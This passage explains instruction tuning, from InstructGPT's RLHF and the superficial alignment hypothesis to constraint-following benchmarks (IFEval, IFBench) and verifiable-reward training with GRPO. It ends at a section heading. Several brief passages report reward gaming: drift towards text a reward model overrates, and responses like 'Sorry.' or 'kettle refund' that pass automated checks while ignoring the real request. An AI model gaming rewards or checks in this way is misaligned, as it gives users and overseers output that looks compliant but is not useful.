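Training consisted of SFT followed by RLHF. The contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts for SFT. For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs of a better and a worse response, and a ranking of nine gives 36, so this was faster than judging pairs one by one. The reward model had 6 billion parameters. If r is the score that it gives a response, its loss for a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻ to a prompt x was

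−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is 0.13 if the better response scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training pushes the scores towards the contractors' order. For the reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and subtracted a penalty from the score when the model moved far from its state after SFT. Without such a penalty, a model can drift towards odd text that the reward model scores highly.

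Contractors compared responses from InstructGPT and GPT-3 to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with worked examples to make it follow instructions. Two researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best opening, so even many hours of careful prompting would probably not have closed the gap. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs.

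The judges had also produced the training data, so the model may have learned their personal taste. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of the data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often. Customers had written the test prompts for InstructGPT, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts written for GPT-3.

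### Why academic tasks served customers less well

Ouyang and colleagues also tuned one version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN dataset and another on T0, using about a million examples from each. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt, and they did worse than a version of GPT-3 trained with SFT on the contractors' 13,000 prompts, without preference training. Much of the difference therefore came from the examples rather than from the later stages of InstructGPT's training.

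Researchers tend to build datasets for tasks that a program can score, such as classification and questions with short answers. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while about 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, or ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Ouyang and colleagues add that research datasets cover too narrow a range of inputs, even when they include many tasks.

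On academic tasks, the order is reversed. In Wang and colleagues' test, Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by 9.9 points despite having a sixteenth as many parameters. Each model did better on requests that resembled its training data, so whether instruction data counts as "general" depends on the requests a model will receive. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the broadest model would combine both types of data, and recent mixtures such as Olmo 3's do so.

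### When a specialist does better

A company with one task and thousands of labelled examples has less need for a general model. In *Specialist or Generalist?*, Shi, Su and colleagues (2023) compared specialist and generalist tuning on the same base model, LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. They tuned each specialist on 10,000 examples of its target task. They tuned one generalist on 52,000 instructions with responses from GPT-4, and another on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples written by people.

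| Target | Generalist, GPT-4 data | Generalist, LIMA | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions | 25.5 | 12.7 | 54.9 |
| Classification on many topics | 53.2 | 46.8 | 80.0 |
| Sentiment in many kinds of text | 68.7 | 51.5 | 90.7 |
| Sentiment in Yelp reviews | 91.7 | 65.5 | 98.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 35.1 | 30.8 | 76.8 |
| Reasoning | 28.0 | 26.6 | 63.4 |
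| Factual questions | 14.8 | 17.3 | 46.4 |

The first row shows ROUGE-L scores, the last shows F1 (a measure of word overlap), and the others show the percentage of correct answers. The specialists scored higher in every row, with the smallest lead on Yelp reviews, where the generalist trained on GPT-4 data already did well. The "specialist" in the first row was trained on 756 datasets with instructions, so it was an instruction-tuned model for academic tasks. Its lead again shows that scores depend heavily on how well the training data match the test.

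These generalists were also weak by later standards. A company now chooses between a small model that it tunes itself and a far larger one that it only has to prompt. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* compares these options for relation extraction, which means identifying how two people or things in a text are connected. According to this 2026 study, tuned models with under a billion parameters rival large models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smallest tuned model has 360 million parameters and needs about 0.6 gigabytes of memory. But the large models received only an instruction and a list of the possible relations, with no worked examples, and their output was limited to 64 tokens, which left no room for extended reasoning. The study therefore doesn't show how the small models would compare with large models that had examples and time to reason.

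Narrow work of this kind is common inside larger systems. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, mentions filters that assign each message one of a fixed set of labels, and steps in which an agent makes a single tool call in a set format. It cites a 2025 estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could replace large ones for 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three open agent systems.

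The saving in money can be much smaller. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of a medical case at $0.0072 with a specialised 7-billion-parameter model, $0.0110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $0.0128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 10,000 cases a year, the specialised model would save $38 to $56, less than the cost of a day's work on tuning, although the paper calls the difference material. At ten million cases, it would save $38,000 to $56,000. The specialised model scores 88.2% on medical tests, compared with 24.0% for general Llama models, but that comparison does not include Claude or Gemini.

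### General tuning before special tuning

A developer can also tune a model on general instruction data first and then on the target task. This helps most when the target is broad and examples are scarce. With 2,000 classification examples, tuning first on the GPT-4 data raised the accuracy of Shi and colleagues' specialist from 65.4% to 71.3%. With 10,000 examples, it added only 0.15 percentage points. It made almost no difference for Yelp reviews, and tuning first on LIMA slightly lowered accuracy on sentiment when there were only 2,000 examples.

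General tuning also helped with requests outside the specialist's training. On 29 classification datasets that Shi and colleagues had held out, specialists scored between 51.0% and 57.6%, and more examples of the training tasks did not reliably help. Tuning on the GPT-4 data first raised these scores by 6.1 points on average. When the researchers reworded the instructions for tasks from training, specialists trained on 2,000 examples scored 6.6 points higher on average if they had general tuning first.

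Factual questions were an exception. Specialist models answered them worse after tuning on the GPT-4 data but better after tuning on LIMA. To find out why, Shi and colleagues kept LIMA's 1,000 instructions and replaced the human responses with ChatGPT's. Performance then fell instead of rising, so the responses were the cause. They think false statements in the machine-written responses interfered with the model's recall of facts. Those responses came from 2023 models, and responses from newer models may do less harm.

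Other studies also found instruction-tuned models to be a good starting point for further training. Dai and colleagues tuned InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 further on single datasets. In the versions with a 7-billion-parameter language model, InstructBLIP scored higher on all four datasets, for example by 72.8% to 69.1% on questions about text in images. Wei and colleagues froze FLAN and LaMDA-PT and trained only a short sequence of numbers that takes the place of a written prompt. FLAN did better in every case, often by more than 10% with only 32 training examples.

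General data can also be mixed with task-specific data. In *Only-IF* (2024), a follow-up to the string experiments, Zhang, Wang and Charton trained a model to apply certain rules of algebra and tested it on more complicated expressions than those in its training data. They replaced some of the training examples with ones for other rules, keeping the dataset the same size. Accuracy rose, then fell as the target rules became too rare. A specialised model can therefore benefit from some variety in its training data, but the best proportion of other examples has to be found by experiment.

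The choice depends on what will change after training. A small specialist model could be enough for the shop from the first section if its summaries never have to change. Otherwise, the shop needs a model that still follows instructions, and narrow tuning can weaken that ability.

| Need | Task-specific tuning | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A known task | Usually more accurate at the same model size, given thousands of examples; can be cheaper to run at high volume | Works without examples of the task; a much larger model may match the specialist |
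| A new task | Usually requires new examples and more training | Often works from a description; Tk-Instruct scored 62.0, against 74.3 after training on the test tasks |
| An added constraint | Usually requires examples that meet the constraint | Takes one more line in the prompt; compliance is better than a base model's but not certain |
| Prompt length | Can be the input alone | The input and an instruction, often one sentence; worked examples can still help |

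## Whether the training adds a skill or changes a default

A base model was pretrained on many summaries, lists and French sentences, and it can produce all of them with the right prompt. Instruction tuning may therefore only change what the model does by default when it receives a request, or it may teach the model a new skill, such as meeting several exact requirements at once. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2023. The answer affects how far people can rely on a tuned model, because a small amount of further training may undo a default that took little training to set.

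### A thousand examples, or three

The view that training changes a default is usually called the superficial alignment hypothesis, a name given to it in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 examples, three quarters of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and used them to tune a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with SFT alone.

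Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. At first it often lost track in longer conversations, failing 15 times in 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 sample conversations to the training data, it failed once in 46 turns. They concluded that the model had learned to converse in pretraining and needed only a little further training to show it.

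Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a 671-word prompt instead of training. The prompt, URIAL, consists of general rules for an assistant and three worked examples in the style of ChatGPT. Models from OpenAI rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. URIAL raised the average for the base version of Llama 2 7B from 2.90 to 4.33, close to the 4.47 that Meta's chat version scored. With two stronger base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, it beat the official tuned versions. In these tests, a long prompt achieved much of the effect of tuning, but the model has to process it with every request.

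Lin and colleagues also measured which tokens tuning changes. They had Llama 2's chat version write a response, then gave the base model the same text up to each point and checked how it ranked the chat version's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

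This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because at each step the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written. After "Thank you for asking! The", the most likely continuation is an answer. Differences in a few tokens can also matter a great deal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but the other 5% could be very hard to work out.

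URIAL did worse on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024). The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the tuned GPT-4. Part of the problem was that URIAL's examples have only one turn. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

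Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30, while tuning on more examples kept improving the models. Prompting still compared well with tuning when data was scarce, since Llama 3.1 8B needed at least 2,000 tuning examples to match the first-turn score of the best prompts. Removing URIAL's written rules made no clear difference to the scores, so the benefit came mostly from the examples. MT-Bench doesn't check whether responses follow those rules, but the result is consistent with a base model copying patterns more readily than it follows written instructions.

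### Training without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues deleted the instructions from the LIMA examples and tuned base models on the responses alone, so the training contained no information about which response belongs to which request. Even so, a model used to judge overall quality rated the resulting Llama 2 7B above a version tuned on the complete examples in 43.3% of comparisons. Equal quality would give 50%, and the base model won 2.4% of its comparisons with that version.

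To explain this, they tested whether a base model already satisfies the inequality

p(right response | instruction) > p(response to another instruction | instruction)

The base version of Llama 2 gave the fitting answer a higher probability than the other answer in 80.4% of pairs, and the tuned version did so in 77.4%. But a base model may give an even higher probability to text that isn't an answer. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives another request a probability of 0.01, the recipe 0.0001 and a job application 0.000001. If training on responses makes all answer-like text a thousand times more likely, the recipe rises to 0.1 and the job application to 0.001. The recipe is now the most likely of the three, although the training never linked recipes to requests for them.

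Training on a single narrow task had a similar, weaker effect. These are the win rates against a version of the same model tuned on the complete LIMA examples:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
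| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model tuned on word problems answered unrelated questions in ordinary prose, but often ended with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. Only the chess models produced their trained output, a list of moves, for almost every request. The shop's summariser could behave like the models tuned on poems or recipes. It would probably still treat a note under a complaint as part of the complaint, but it might well answer a request for a recipe with a recipe. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test a specialised model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

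The researchers even got some instruction-following from three hand-written rules, which made the end-of-text token more likely as the response grew, penalised repeated tokens and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens throughout the response. Llama 2 with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons. That win rate shows that the model now tends to answer, which is a much weaker result than following a request exactly. The researchers printed three sample responses and considered only one really good.

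These results seem to conflict with those of Wei and colleagues, whose version of FLAN tuned without instructions did badly on held-out tasks. Differences in the data and tests probably explain the conflict. Wei and colleagues' training outputs were often short labels, and their tests required correct answers to specific tasks. Hewitt and colleagues trained on full answers and had a judge compare open-ended responses. Training on responses alone can teach a model to answer, but the model may still need instructions in its training to learn to identify an unfamiliar task.

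### What an altered instruction reveals

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) examines whether tuned models use the meaning of an instruction. Kung and Peng trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the same collection of tasks as Tk-Instruct, but altered the instructions. In one version, they reduced the definition of each classification task to its list of allowed labels and deleted the definitions of most other tasks. For example, a request to decide whether a review is positive or negative would become just "positive" and "negative". In another version, they kept the definitions but gave the worked examples in the training prompts wrong answers in the right format.

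Models trained and tested with the reduced definitions scored almost as well as those given the full ones. Wrong examples in training did almost no harm when there were at most 50 training items per task, and slight harm at 200.

Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with random guessing, which scores 42.6% on classification by picking any label from the allowed list. Training on one item per task raised the share of valid labels from 27% to 97% and accuracy from 12.78% to 43%. Almost all of that accuracy gain could have come from learning what an answer should look like. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, which is more than guessing explains.

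The prompts in the definition experiment also contained two correct worked examples, so the model could often infer the task without a definition. Without worked examples, Wang and colleagues' models did much better with full definitions than with short labels. Kung and Peng's result therefore means only that a model can do without definitions when examples give the same information.

Their finding applies to models such as Tk-Instruct and T0, which were tuned on converted research datasets and tested on new tasks of the same sort. They did not study RLHF or any model with more than 7 billion parameters. They did test Alpaca, whose training data was closer to what users ask for. When reduced definitions replaced the full ones at test time, Alpaca's classification accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%, but its score on other tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Alpaca evidently used the content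 of the definitions, and current assistants have had far more training of this kind.

### Where a few examples fall short

LIMA's first version could not reliably follow instructions about structure, such as requests for bullet points or named sections. After Zhou and colleagues added six training examples with such requirements, the model wrote a marketing plan with the five requested sections, although its training data contained no marketing plans. The small number of added examples supports the view that training changes a default. But the original thousand examples had not been enough for this kind of instruction, and the researchers checked the improvement on only a few questions.

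Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured exact requirements on a larger scale. They tuned base models on growing numbers of examples and tested them on IFEval, where a program checks each requirement. The scores roughly followed a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For Llama 3 8B tuned on Conifer, a dataset of requests with many constraints, a was 31.06 and b was 11.90. The curve gives a score of about 46 after 100 examples and 64 after 5,000. For Dolly, a dataset of ordinary requests, the corresponding scores are 38 and 46. Doubling the data raises the score by about 6% with Conifer and 3% with Dolly. Much of the gain comes early, as expected if training changes a default, but scores keep rising after a thousand examples, and the size of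 the gain depends on the kind of data. The fit was less regular for instruction-following than for mathematics.

They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 mathematical word problems. On new problems, the LIMA version was right 14.7% of the time and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the responses, it preferred the LIMA version's in 84.4% of cases and the other's in 0.24%. This is their most damaging result for the hypothesis, because the original evidence for LIMA, URIAL and response-only training came from this type of comparison, which can reward good style even when the answer is wrong.

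Human judges make the same mistake. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. One answer about machine learning had the same overview, list and summary layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

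Copying a stronger model's style did not transfer its knowledge, which supports the part of the hypothesis that says knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. However, training on 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia greatly improved accuracy on similar questions. Fine-tuning can therefore add more than style when the examples concentrate on one ability.

### Changes inside the model

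Researchers can also compare a model's internal state before and after tuning. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a piece of information from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that probes fitted to base models also work on their instruction-tuned versions, even for information that the tuned models refuse to give. This suggests that tuning left the stored information largely in place and changed whether the model expresses it.

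*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate shallow changes from deeper ones. The researchers defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain when they adjust only its last layer, which turns the internal numbers into token probabilities. Adjusting that layer eliminated toxic responses on their test and raised accuracy on mathematical word problems from 3.7% to 14.0%, but the fully tuned model still did better on those problems and on a test of factual accuracy. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of what tuning changes is style, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial.

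A gain in mathematics need not mean new knowledge, though. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models' answers to each question before and after training, and corrected for lucky guesses. Instruction tuning turned a substantial number of wrong answers in mathematics into right ones, but it also made some right answers wrong, especially on culture and general knowledge. The researchers think the tuned models mostly got better at using what they already knew. Their method cannot confirm this, because it records only whether an answer is right.

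### How much information is missing

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the question of whether tuning is superficial with one of quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra weights, and its length is measured in bits after compression. The shorter it is, the less the model lacks. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs, and their figures are upper limits.

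On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits (about 500 bytes) raised the pretrained Olmo 3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on a standard measure of quality. Its best score on IFEval, 68.5%, took 25 million bits (about 3 megabytes), more than 6,000 times as much but still far less than the terabytes of pretraining data. A version that had completed all the later stages of training came close to its best score with just over one kilobyte. In a smaller model, SmolLM3, the later training also raised the best score, from 49.6% to 70.5%. Both models had trained on IFEval-style data in those stages, which may account for part of the improvement.

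These figures make "default" and "skill" look like two ends of a scale. Translating into French is close to a default for this model because it needs only a short cue to do it well. Meeting exact constraints takes much more information, but far less than learning a language does.

The results also depend on the data used to pretrain the base model. Olmo 3's developers put instruction data into the last part of its pretraining, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a version from before that stage. Llama 2's training data is not public, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated their tests on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data, and got similar results.

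Even that model's training data included instructions and answers. Such pairs are common enough on the web that 600 of LIMA's 1,000 examples came from Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Newer web text probably also contains responses from assistants, since Gudibande and colleagues gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

### From "few examples" to "nothing new"

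The number of examples used in training does not prove whether a model learned something new. A chess player can learn a variant from a single sentence because they already know the rest of the rules, but the variant is still new to them. Likewise, a thousand examples may be enough to combine the base model's abilities into behaviour that it never showed. Conversely, if a model needs 5,000 examples to meet constraints consistently, the training may be making an existing ability more dependable.

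The two views predict different kinds of failure. If a model lacks only the right default, a clearer prompt or one good example should fix the problem, and training on something else could bring the problem back. If it lacks a skill, rewording the prompt should help little, and the model should need training on the right data to improve. Answering a request at all looks like a default, since so many unrelated methods produce it. Meeting exact constraints looks more like a skill, or at least like something that needs its own training data.

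Training that only changes a model's default can still make it much more reliable. When software always picked the most likely token and discouraged repetition, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench without examples, close to the 7.00 it reached with URIAL's examples. Zhao and colleagues found that the base version's score depended heavily on these settings and fell when the software chose less likely tokens more often. The tuned version scored about the same at every setting they tried.

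## Measuring and training compliance with checkable constraints

A short program can check whether a response has at most 25 words or contains the word "refund". Researchers use such programs to test how reliably models meet exact requirements, and developers use them in training to reward responses that pass. This training makes models much more compliant, and part of the gain carries over to kinds of constraints not used in training. But the programs check only the constraints, so a model can learn to satisfy them and neglect the rest of the request.

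### IFEval and its four scores

The best-known test of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They wanted a test without judges, because human judges are slow and expensive and a judging model may be biased. They therefore left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone", which people interpret differently, and collected 25 types of constraint that a program can check:

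| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Use exactly a given number of bullet points |
| Keywords | 4 | Leave out certain words |
| Length | 4 | Answer in at least, around or at most a given number of words |
| Upper and lower case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
| Content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Combinations | 2 | Give two different responses, separated by six asterisks |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
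| Language | 1 | Respond entirely in a given language |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

To write the prompts, they attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request, such as writing an essay. They then used a language model to filter out illogical combinations and reword the rest, since a model being tested might otherwise do well just by recognising one phrasing. They checked every prompt by hand and kept 541.

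The strict check tests the response exactly as the model produced it, which can be too harsh. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model bolds that sentence, the asterisks around it make a simple comparison fail. The loose check therefore also tests versions of the response with the bold and italic marks removed, the first line deleted (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line deleted, or any combination of these edits. This gives eight versions, including the unedited one, and a constraint counts as met if any version passes.

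IFEval gives two scores under each check. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints the model met. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which it met every constraint.

### One response scored by hand

Suppose that the shop from the first section gives a model this prompt:

> Write a reply to the customer with the cracked kettle. Use at most 25 words and no commas, and include the words "kettle" and "refund".

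The model responds:

> Sure, here is a reply:
>
> We are sorry that your kettle arrived late and cracked. We will refund the full price and the delivery charge within five working days.

| Constraint | Strict check | Loose check |
|---|---|---|
| Includes "kettle" and "refund" | met | met |
| No commas | not met (comma after "Sure") | met without the first line |
| At most 25 words | not met (29 words) | met without the first line (24 words) |
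| Instruction-level accuracy | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Prompt-level accuracy | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

If an employee copies only the reply into an email, the loose result is fair. But if software sends the whole output, the customer gets 29 words and a comma. Zhou and colleagues warn that the loose check can therefore wrongly pass responses to prompts with word limits, and they use it to supplement the strict check.

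Neither check covers anything except the three constraints. The two-word reply "kettle refund" would get full marks on all four scores.

In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of IFEval's constraints under the strict check, but it met every constraint in only 76.9% of prompts. PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, scored 55.8% and 43.1% on the same two measures. The per-prompt score matters more to a company that uses responses without reviewing them, since one broken constraint can make a response useless.

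IFEval soon became too easy to show differences between the best models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on it, but that the score fell by 18.3% when the model had to get ten similar versions of each prompt right.

### IFBench and the overfitting to IFEval

High scores on IFEval could mean that models had learned to meet exact requirements in general, or that they had learned IFEval's 25 types. To find out, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built a test called IFBench from 58 new types of constraint. Some came from asking people what constraints they had tried with language models. The researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. These are some of the constraints:

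- Use two statements for every question.
- Never start two consecutive words with the same letter.
- Put a certain keyword in a certain sentence.
- Make each sentence longer than the previous one by a fixed number of words.

The researchers added one or two constraints to each of 300 prompts, most of them real user requests from a previously unreleased part of WildChat. People checked that each constraint made sense for its request. For instance, a constraint about code does not fit a request for a summary.

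Most leading models did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where most of the researchers worked, lists these 2025 scores on the code page for the benchmark, Ai2's *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95.0 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 52.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.6 | 37.3 |

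Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular constraints better than the general skill. The gap in scores is weak evidence for this by itself, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints, such as writing a paragraph in which no two neighbouring words share a first letter. But developers had also trained models on IFEval's types of constraint. Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 model, for example, describes generating training data by combining requests with constraints from IFEval's list. The researchers' training experiments, described below, provide stronger evidence because they changed the training constraints and kept the tests the same.

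Scores on IFBench have risen since then. As of late November 2026, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis lists Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The top score had hardly changed since May, when Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%.

A model's general ability predicts its score poorly. In May, according to Ai2 (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while three leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis' index of overall ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained that laboratories put most of their later training into coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction-following. This fits the previous section's finding that exact constraints need their own training data.

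### How a checker trains a model

A program that can test a response can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Tülu 3 team used RLVR to train its open models to follow constraints in 2024, but this last stage of training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score only from 81.1 to 82.4. Pyatkin and colleagues got much larger gains by using more varied constraints and group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

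The software first gives the model a prompt with constraints and has it write several different responses, 16 in these experiments. Programs then check each response and give it a reward r. GRPO compares that reward with those of the other responses in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The result, called the advantage, is positive for responses that did better than the group's average and negative for those that did worse. Training then lowers this loss, which leaves out GRPO's limits on how far one update can move the model:

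L = −[A₁ log p(y₁ | x) + A₂ log p(y₂ | x) + A₃ log p(y₃ | x) + …]

For a response with a positive advantage, this works like the SFT loss, except that the model wrote the example itself, so nobody has to write a good response in advance. A negative advantage makes the response less likely.

Suppose that the prompt is "Apologise for the cracked kettle in at most 12 words, without commas", that the model writes four responses, and that a response earns a reward of 1 only if it meets both constraints:

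| Response | Words | Commas | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are sorry that your kettle arrived late with a cracked lid. | 12 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Sorry, your kettle arrived with a cracked lid. | 8 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| We are very sorry that the kettle we sent you had a cracked lid. | 14 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sorry. | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the two passing responses get an advantage of 1 and the other two get −1. If only the first response had passed, its advantage would have been 1.73 and the others' −0.58. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The bare "Sorry." gets the same reward as the proper apology, which causes the problem discussed at the end of this section.

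If all four responses to a prompt pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, therefore count the prompts with both passes and failures to estimate how much a model can still learn. A model must already meet a constraint at least occasionally before this training can make it do so regularly.

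Tuned models are often able to comply with a prompt's constraints but do so unreliably. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) let the SFT version of Tülu 3 try each IFEval prompt 64 times. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant response was over 20 percentage points higher than with a single try. Earlier training also gives RLVR a better starting point. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, a model scored 89.7 on IFEval when RLVR followed both SFT and DPO, compared with 85.8 when RLVR followed SFT alone.

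The checkers were also more useful for RLVR than for DPO. For DPO, the researchers had five models respond to prompts with up to five constraints, then paired responses that met every constraint with responses that broke at least one. The models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of cases and mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts, so there were few good examples for the hard ones. Training the same starting model with DPO gave an IFEval score of 79.7, while GRPO gave 89.7. The difference on IFBench was much smaller, with 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO.

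### Which constraints carry over to new ones

For their training data, Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and added constraints of IFEval's 25 types and of 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. Most runs used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts and took about a day on eight processors. These are the results for the version of Tülu 3 that had been through SFT and DPO:

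| Test | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, overall | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench, overall | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, constraints on words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench, constraints on sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| IFBench, format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench, counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |

The model's IFBench score rose by 19.1 points although it had not trained on any of the benchmark's constraints, so some of what it learned generalized to new constraints. It still failed more than half the test.

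The researchers then varied the training data to find out what helps models follow unseen constraints. One variable was the number of constraints in each prompt, from one to six. Training on up to five or six constraints gave better scores than training on up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two.

They also varied the number of constraint types used in training, always including their 29 new types and adding 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they included. Training on a test's own types therefore raises the score on that test without a matching gain elsewhere, which supports the view that high IFEval scores partly reflect overfitting.

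The range of numbers in the constraints also mattered. In one version of the training data, for example, the maximum number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40, while in the test it ranged from 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range, even though the type of constraint was the same. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the test's exact range, and often better.

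Some kinds of constraint need direct training more than others. Leaving all length constraints or all keyword constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score the most. Leaving out constraints on letter case or format hardly changed it, possibly because the model was already good at them.

The timing of a constraint also matters. In a second version of IFBench, the user makes a request, gets a response and only then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.8 on ordinary IFBench prompts after training on a mixture of this format and ordinary prompts, and 45.9 after training on ordinary prompts alone. Its score on rewrites hardly changed, at 72.9 and 71.7.

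RLVR does not require an instruction-tuned model. After training, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.7 on IFBench, compared with 45.9 for the instruction-tuned version. But the base models used a template that made them reason before answering, with room for five times as many tokens, so the advantage may come from the reasoning. The trained base model was a poor assistant in other respects, scoring only 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

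### What code cannot check

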